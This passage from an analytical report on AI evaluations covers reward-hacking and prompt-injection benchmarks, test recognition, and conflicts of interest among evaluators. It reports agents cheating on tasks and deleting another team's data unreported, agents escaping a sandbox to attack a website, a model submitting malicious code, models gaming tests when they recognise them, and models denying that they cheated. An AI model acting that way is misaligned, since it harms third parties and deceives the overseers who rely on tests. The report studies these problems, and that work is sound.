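| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− |

Five of the six original companies had a better grade after a year, and none had a worse one. But the organisers had cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and then raised it to 35, and the grading panel had changed too. Zhipu's grades went from D to F and back to D within 12 months. This more likely reflects the changes in graders and criteria than Zhipu abandoning its safety work and then resuming it.

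Some companies changed their practices, though not necessarily because of the index. Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, two months after getting an F, but it had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the first edition came out. Writing a framework is also much easier than showing that it would keep a dangerous model under control. In both 2025 editions, no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

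The index is therefore a useful summary of expert opinion at one moment, but its grades are a poor measure of progress. Tracking individual practices, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, would work better because the results don't depend on who sits on the panel.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. Its researchers run the models instead of grading a company's documents. One of the 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior AI researchers call reward hacking.

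The cheating benchmark described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring program, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated for each scenario and averages the 25 results.

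| Model or group | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If GPT-6.2 Astra had about as many runs, the 3.3-point gap between the two models has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could be due to chance.

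An average over 25 scenarios can also hide different patterns of cheating. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of its attempts in every scenario. A buyer could work around the first problem by not using the agent for that kind of job. Gray Swan publishes its results by model and environment, which should help buyers tell these cases apart.

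Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders have to rely largely on its judgement of what counts as cheating. Some shortcuts are plainly dishonest, but others might seem resourceful to a different reader.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. A rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't mean that an agent will cheat on less than 1% of tasks at work.

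Other benchmarks on the tracker measure how well models resist attacks, and the results depend on how many tries an attacker gets. The main score for chemical weapons is the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 15 times would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.986¹⁵) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under persistent attack.

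Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Over 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google has one of the best models on this test and the worst one on cheating. A single overall safety rank would hide this difference, although publishing many separate ranks lets every developer advertise its best one.

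Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch asked six developers for comment, but the article contains no replies. The tracker is only days old, so no developer has had time to train a new model in response.

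Opus 5.5 already had a much lower cheating rate than Opus 5, and the tracker can't have caused that, because Anthropic made both models before it existed. Developers had other reasons to act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of such incidents. If cheating rates fall in 2027, these incidents may have contributed as much as the public scores.

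### When a model recognises a test

A model may cheat less in a test because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Suppose it cheats at rate r when it takes a task to be real and at rate s when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, its measured rate is

(1 − q)r + qs

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4%. A later model that behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests scores 1%. The tracker would show a fourfold improvement, although users would see no difference.

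Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. MIRI describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. A model that recognises a test can raise its rank by looking up the answers if the test measures knowledge, or by behaving well only until the test ends if it measures honesty.

Researchers can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's alignment researchers found such remarks in some of their audits. For their main case studies they chose runs in which the model hadn't said it was in an evaluation, but they acknowledge that this is far from enough, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Dropping the runs with such remarks may also leave different kinds of task, so the remaining runs may not represent the model's usual behaviour either.

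It can be hard to tell whether a model believed its actions in a test were real. In a July 2026 test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers didn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

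The attack is less worrying if the agent thought the project was part of the exercise than if it knew the project was real, because its behaviour would then be weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can also do more damage. A test that gives an agent a live internet connection and no safeguards is convincing because the agent's mistakes can affect real people. A safer option is to replay recorded jobs from ordinary use in a closed copy of the original system. If the model behaves the same way there as in the written scenarios, recognising tests probably has little effect on its score.

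### Training away the behaviour that was tested

A developer can also remove the behaviour a test looks for and leave the underlying tendency in place. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of jobs, in four equally common ways: searching for published answers, reading hidden files, editing the scoring program and deleting other people's work. A public test covers the first two. After the developer trains those away, the cheating rate on the test falls from 10% to zero, while the true rate falls only from 20% to 10%. If the agent switches to the other two methods whenever it can't use the first two, the true rate doesn't fall at all. This is the safety version of a problem in the theory of scoring rules, where developers put no effort into tasks that aren't scored.

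Outsiders have little chance of telling which of these has happened. Companies publish results on many alignment tests, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal this either. Constantin reported that most of the models in the UK institute's cheating tests didn't admit to cheating when questioned.

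*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives some idea of how cheating can change form when instructions change. It reports results for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and the researchers audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were false.

The researchers then told the models not to cheat. The strictest version of the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when given an instruction not to cheat. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test, so monitoring only web searches would have overstated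 the improvement.

This experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, so it can only suggest what a developer's training would do. The researchers looked for every form of cheating, and the total still fell by about three quarters. Pressure on known forms of misconduct therefore seems to do some good, and it may eliminate more misconduct than it shifts into other forms.

Some evidence also suggests that cheating is part of a broader tendency. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA. Training a model to do tasks honestly in many settings might likewise make it more honest in others. The research doesn't establish this, because a model could equally learn to avoid only the shortcuts that its trainers catch.

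### What varied and repeated tests can add

Organisers can check for narrow training by adding new scenarios in each round and reporting them separately. If a model's cheating rate falls from 12% to 2% on last year's scenarios but is 11% on new ones of the same kind, the developer has mostly fixed only the old cases. If both rates are about 2%, the improvement probably extends to cases the developer hadn't seen. The model may still be recognising the tests, so organisers also need to run the checks for recognition. Gray Swan could make this comparison with its private scenarios if it wrote new ones regularly and kept running the old ones.

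New scenarios have to offer new ways to cheat, just as tests of ability need new kinds of items. Changing only the names and file sizes in the shared-store task would produce a new item with the same way to cheat.

Gray Swan gets varied attacks from the public, and prizes give people a reason to keep inventing new ones. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymous models and broke through their safeguards 157,308 times, or about once in 36 messages. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that tests with predefined attacks create a false sense of security. It reports that participants in an earlier competition got all 50 agents to break their rules, about once in every 25 chats. Zou advocates Gray Swan's approach and so isn't a neutral judge, but the result is a strong reason to doubt any fixed list of attacks.

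The success rates from the two competitions don't show a trend, because one counts chats and the other counts messages, and both the models and the attackers had changed. Kolter says attackers used to succeed by telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but now they write long passages that pass for legitimate instructions or context. A success rate that stays the same for a year could mean that models have improved about as fast as attackers. Running old attacks on new models, and new attacks on old models, would show how much each had improved.

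A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem for tests of hidden instructions than for tests of cheating. A model that resists hidden instructions whenever it detects signs of an attack should do the same in real use, because real attacks contain the same signs. In a cheating test, however, the model may behave honestly because it detects signs that it is being watched.

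Complaints from ordinary users are a check that developers cannot prepare a model for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public posts about misbehaving agents and has published 3,607 of them. A language model labelled 217 of these reports as reward hacking and 622 as destructive actions, with some reports given several labels. It rated 121 reports as severe.

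Nobody has verified these reports, and they include only misbehaviour that someone noticed and posted about. Researchers can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from them, because nobody outside the companies knows how many jobs the agents did. With that number, researchers could check whether a model that cheats a tenth as often on a public test also draws fewer complaints per job. But Wan and colleagues found that usage is one of the subjects developers disclose least about.

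## Who runs, pays for and checks the evaluation

Organisers have to pay in every round to write new scenarios, rerun old ones and check whether models recognise a test. Among companies, the developers of the tested models have the most reason to fund this work.

### Why independent tests are short of money

A useful public benchmark is what economists call a public good. One person's use of the results doesn't limit anyone else's, and organisers can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. A hospital, a regulator and a rival developer can all read the same ranking for free.

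*The Benchmark Ceiling* treats this as a decision about how much to spend on keeping a test valid. If I is the spending, C(I) its cost, B the resulting validity and V(B) the value of that validity to society, the best amount is the one that maximises V(B) − C(I). An organiser that collects only a share α of the value will instead maximise

αV(B) − C(I)

and will therefore spend too little. In an invented example, spending I million dollars a year produces 4√I million dollars of value. Society would gain most if the organiser spent $4 million, which would produce $8 million of value. An organiser that collects a quarter of the value does best to spend only $250,000, which produces $2 million.

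The spending also has to continue, because a test saturates as models improve and then needs harder questions. The paper assumes that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write such questions. Its evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

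These data show that expert judgement is expensive, but we would need prices over time to show that replacing questions costs more as models improve. Micro1 also supplies these experts, so it benefits if buyers think they are scarce. Organisers don't always need harder questions. Kelly and colleagues separated the top models with easy questions by requiring consistent answers, and Arena's visitors write its prompts for free. But someone still has to run the models and audit the questions, so the claim that upkeep never ends is better supported than the claim that its cost must keep rising.

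An organiser can earn more from an evaluation by keeping the ranking free and selling something extra, such as a detailed analysis of where a model loses. Developers are the obvious customers. Selling to them helps fund the evaluation but gives the organiser a reason to please the companies it ranks.

### Why higher stakes attract influence

*The Benchmark Ceiling* adds this danger to its theory by letting a developer spend effort ℓ on influencing the test. The weight of question j becomes

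ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓaⱼ

where ωⱼ⁰ is the original weight, aⱼ shows whether the question suits the developer's model, and λ measures how open the organiser is to influence. The developer receives a reward R(s) for its score s, and pays for improving its model, for training towards the test and for the influence itself. The paper concludes that the return to influence grows with both the stakes, R′(s), and λ.

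Suppose each extra point is worth r to the developer, and ℓ units of influence over the organiser add λℓ points and cost ½ℓ². The developer chooses ℓ = rλ, which inflates its score by rλ² points. If r = 4 and λ = 0.5, the score is one point too high. Doubling the stakes, r, makes it two points too high, while doubling the organiser's susceptibility to influence, λ, makes it four. An organiser can do little about how much money depends on its ranking, but it can make itself harder to influence, which in this example reduces inflation more than the same percentage cut in the stakes would.

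The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper's equation for a model's score doesn't contain the question weights, so the argument must also assume that extra weight on favourable questions raises the score. The argument also leaves out opposing pressure from rivals and the damage to an organiser caught taking sides. The paper doesn't measure how often developers influence tests.

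Its account of how influence works is more useful. Organisers decide which abilities to test, which failures to ignore and when to retire a question. Each choice can favour somebody even if no one alters a weight after the fact and every number is true. Baack and colleagues found that many benchmark authors come from industry, which shows that developers have the opportunity to shape these choices, but not that they abuse it.

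### How Arena became a business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. In its announcement, LMArena wrote that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation services. Maginative reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that one option was to charge developers for evaluations. In September 2025, LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers" that provides analyses based on its visitors' feedback.

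| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

Cooley, Arena's law firm, announced in *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) that the January round was led by the venture capital firm Felicis and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Both firms had already invested in companies that Arena ranks, Khosla in OpenAI and Lightspeed in Anthropic.

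"Annualised" revenue is a recent rate scaled to a full year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't recur automatically as a subscription would. Felicis wrote earlier that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. The service launched in September and reached a rate of $30 million a year by December, so actual sales were probably below $10 million, and Felicis must have meant an annual rate too.

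The market research firm Sacra points out that this pricing ties Arena's growth to how actively developers test and release models. Arena therefore has a financial reason to encourage testing, and the public limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues asked for could cost it money.

Arena ranks models and also helps developers improve them. When it tests unreleased models, it removes personal and sensitive information from conversations and shares them with the models' developers "to help them improve their models". According to The Next Web, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell human feedback for post-training.

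### The conflict of interest and Arena's safeguards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* objected to Arena's private testing and unequal access to data about five months before Arena launched its first paid service. Income from that service therefore can't explain the practices the paper describes, but it gives Arena a reason to keep them.

Arena also has a strong reason to stay honest, because developers advertise its rankings only as long as people trust them. It promised at the start that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". Favouring one big customer would anger the others, which protects large developers from one another. A university or small company that buys nothing has less protection, because Arena could favour all its paying customers over everyone else without upsetting any of them. Even if every score is accurate, customers who learn more about what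 Arena's voters like will probably win more votes with their next models.

The first of the company's three main safeguards is open code. Anyone can read how its Arena-Rank program turns votes into scores and run it on their own data. When LMArena released Arena-Rank to replace its older public code, it acknowledged that the older code had not been maintained after Arena became a company.

Arena also releases some of its votes, and the instructions for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* show how to build a leaderboard from a public set of about 140,000. These votes allow only a partial check, so the conclusion in Arena's policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" is too strong. The text leaderboard rests on more than five million votes, so 140,000 would be less than 3% of them. Confidence intervals from a random sample of that size would be about six times as wide, and a published interval of ±5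 points would become about ±30. An outsider could confirm that the program works and that the broad order is right, but could not tell which model came first or whether Arena had picked the released votes fairly.

The third safeguard is a public log of changes to the leaderboard and its methods, which Arena has kept since July 2025. Some entries are minor, such as Arena renaming a Grok model to show more clearly which version it had tested. Readers can use the log to match a jump in the ranking to a change in the rules, as with the revised agent scores in October 2026, but they can't tell from it whether a customer asked for the change.

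None of these safeguards deals with money. Arena's evaluation policy has detailed rules for unreleased models, but it doesn't mention paying customers or separate the people who sell to developers from those who set the rules. That gap matters more as Arena moves into safety. According to its *Product Changelog*, on 8 October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. Arena has to decide which actions count as unauthorised, and some of the agents it evaluates belong to its customers.

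### Evaluators that also sell training data

The conflict is sharper at companies whose main business is supplying training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines private evaluators such as Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards, and starts with their advantages. A private company can keep its questions secret and pay experts to write and judge difficult material. It also has an income, which partly solves the funding problem.

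Bansal and Maini's first worry is that an evaluator could have a financial incentive to choose questions that suit its customers. Scale AI's website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while the company was also ranking their models. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in Scale AI's SEAL rankings.

Their other worry applies even if everyone is honest. If the same experts write answers to train a model and later judge it, they may prefer it because it writes the way they do. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o played Alpha's experts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. Each company answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both companies then judged the two copies' responses to 805 new requests.

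| Judge | Preferred the model trained on Alpha's answers | Preferred the model trained on Beta's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge moved the result by almost 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. On Arena's scale, Alpha's model was about 5 points ahead when Alpha judged and about 77 points behind when Beta did.

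The experiment can't show how biased each judge was. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-preference of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two evaluate. But both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes (407 − 314 and 489 − 396), divided by different totals. Beta was responsible for nearly all the bias if the models were equally good, but Alpha was responsible for some of it if Beta's model was better.

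One language model playing a whole staff also has more uniform tastes than hundreds of people would, so real companies might show less bias, unless strict style guides make their experts judge alike. The result is good evidence that honest judges can tilt a ranking, but a poor basis for estimating how much they do so at any real company.

Bansal and Maini recommend separating the people who help train models from those who evaluate them, as banks separate divisions whose interests conflict. They also want evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" naming their business ties to developers. Separation addresses both of their concerns. With disclosure, readers only learn where conflicts of interest might exist, but publishing the statement takes almost no effort.

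### PeerBench: spreading control among many people

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose dividing control of the test so that no single company has to be trusted. They contrast AI testing with financial markets, which rely on agencies like Moody's. Moody's is an awkward model, since companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, and it gave its top rating to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis.

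Their system, PeerBench, works like this.

1. Contributors and reviewers register with credentials such as a university email address and deposit collateral. Developers register their models.
2. A contributor submits a secret test and a program to mark it. The system records a code that would reveal any later change to either.
3. A central server arranges for every registered model to take the test once. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.
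4. The server randomly assigns at least three reviewers, who see small portions of the test as images and rate its quality from −1 to 2. Ratings from reviewers with better reputations count for more.
5. The test joins a pool of live tests, with a weight based on its quality and its contributor's reputation. A model's overall score is the weighted average across tests.
6. The server retires worthless tests first and otherwise the oldest. It then publishes each retired test with all the answers, scores and reviews, and never uses it again.
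7. Reputations change after each round. People who submit malicious tests or consistently depart from the consensus can lose their collateral, which goes to honest participants.

The weight of a test is

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 min(2, ρ/100)}

where q is its average quality rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation, which grows with the total quality of their past tests. The highest possible weight is 2. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers rate zero, and still gets a little for one they rate −0.8. Established contributors could therefore submit poor tests that count. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and making the weight zero whenever q is zero or less would fix this.

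PeerBench has not been shown to work at scale. Wohnig and colleagues put a prototype online, but they report no rankings, participant numbers or tests against cheating. They call for more research on its economic security, which it needs mainly because of the risk of collusion.

A contributor could send a test to a friendly developer before submitting it. The recorded code would not reveal this, because it only proves that nobody has changed the test since, and the test would still look fair after publication. Wohnig and colleagues expect to catch such leaks by comparing a model's scores across contributors, but large gaps can also arise without cheating. Suppose a model gets 75% on one contributor's 50 questions and 60% elsewhere. With 100 contributors and 40 models, there are 4,000 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 60 gaps that large. A contributor who honestly tests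 an unusual skill would produce them too.

Reviewers could also collude. If a group controls 20% of the reviewers, it will hold at least two of the three places on about 10% of tests. It can then set the consensus on those tests, and because the system rewards agreement with the consensus, its members gain reputation while the honest third reviewer loses some. Reviewers can also see one another's ratings, so they can easily copy the majority. The reputation formula uses correlation, which ignores the level of the ratings, so someone who always rates tests one point above the consensus has a perfect record.

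Collateral deters cheating only if contributors expect to lose more than they could gain. If a contributor deposits $1,000 and has a 50% chance of losing it, leaking tests costs $500 on average, and a developer could easily pay more than that for a lead in the rankings. As PeerBench scores became more valuable, the deposits would have to rise and would begin to exclude the students and volunteers the system depends on.

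PeerBench would still need someone to run the server. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a neutral body such as NIST, paid for by submission fees and public funds. *The Benchmark Ceiling* goes further and proposes public institutes with legal protection from the companies they test. Public funding would remove developers' control over the budget, but a government may favour some of its own country's companies and can cut the budget whenever its priorities change.

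### What an outsider can check

Readers can check four things about any evaluation, even though they can't watch the organiser choose questions or talk to customers. Arena's position in late 2026 shows how these checks work.

| Check | What to look for | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Dated rules for entering, pairing and retiring models, with a record of changes | Yes, though the rules leave Arena a lot of discretion |
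| All submissions logged | Every version a developer tested, including those it withdrew | No, private results go only to the developer |
| Reproducible scoring | Code and enough data to recalculate the published ranking | The code and part of the data |
| Disclosed funding | Who pays, how much, and what they get in return | Arena names its investors, but its policy doesn't cover customers |

For tests with secret questions, *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends much the same split as Truong and colleagues. Organisers should publish how they find their experts, check for contamination and retire questions. Organisers can also let an independent auditor rerun the scoring.

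When an organiser discloses its funding, researchers can also check its scores for favouritism. They could use tests from unconnected organisers to predict where each model should rank, then see whether paying customers' models do better than predicted on the evaluation they pay for. If so, the organiser may be favouring those customers, or the customers may be using what they bought to train their models to appeal to the evaluation's voters. Companies may also simply pay for evaluations on which they already do well, which a comparison from before and after each company became a customer would help rule out.
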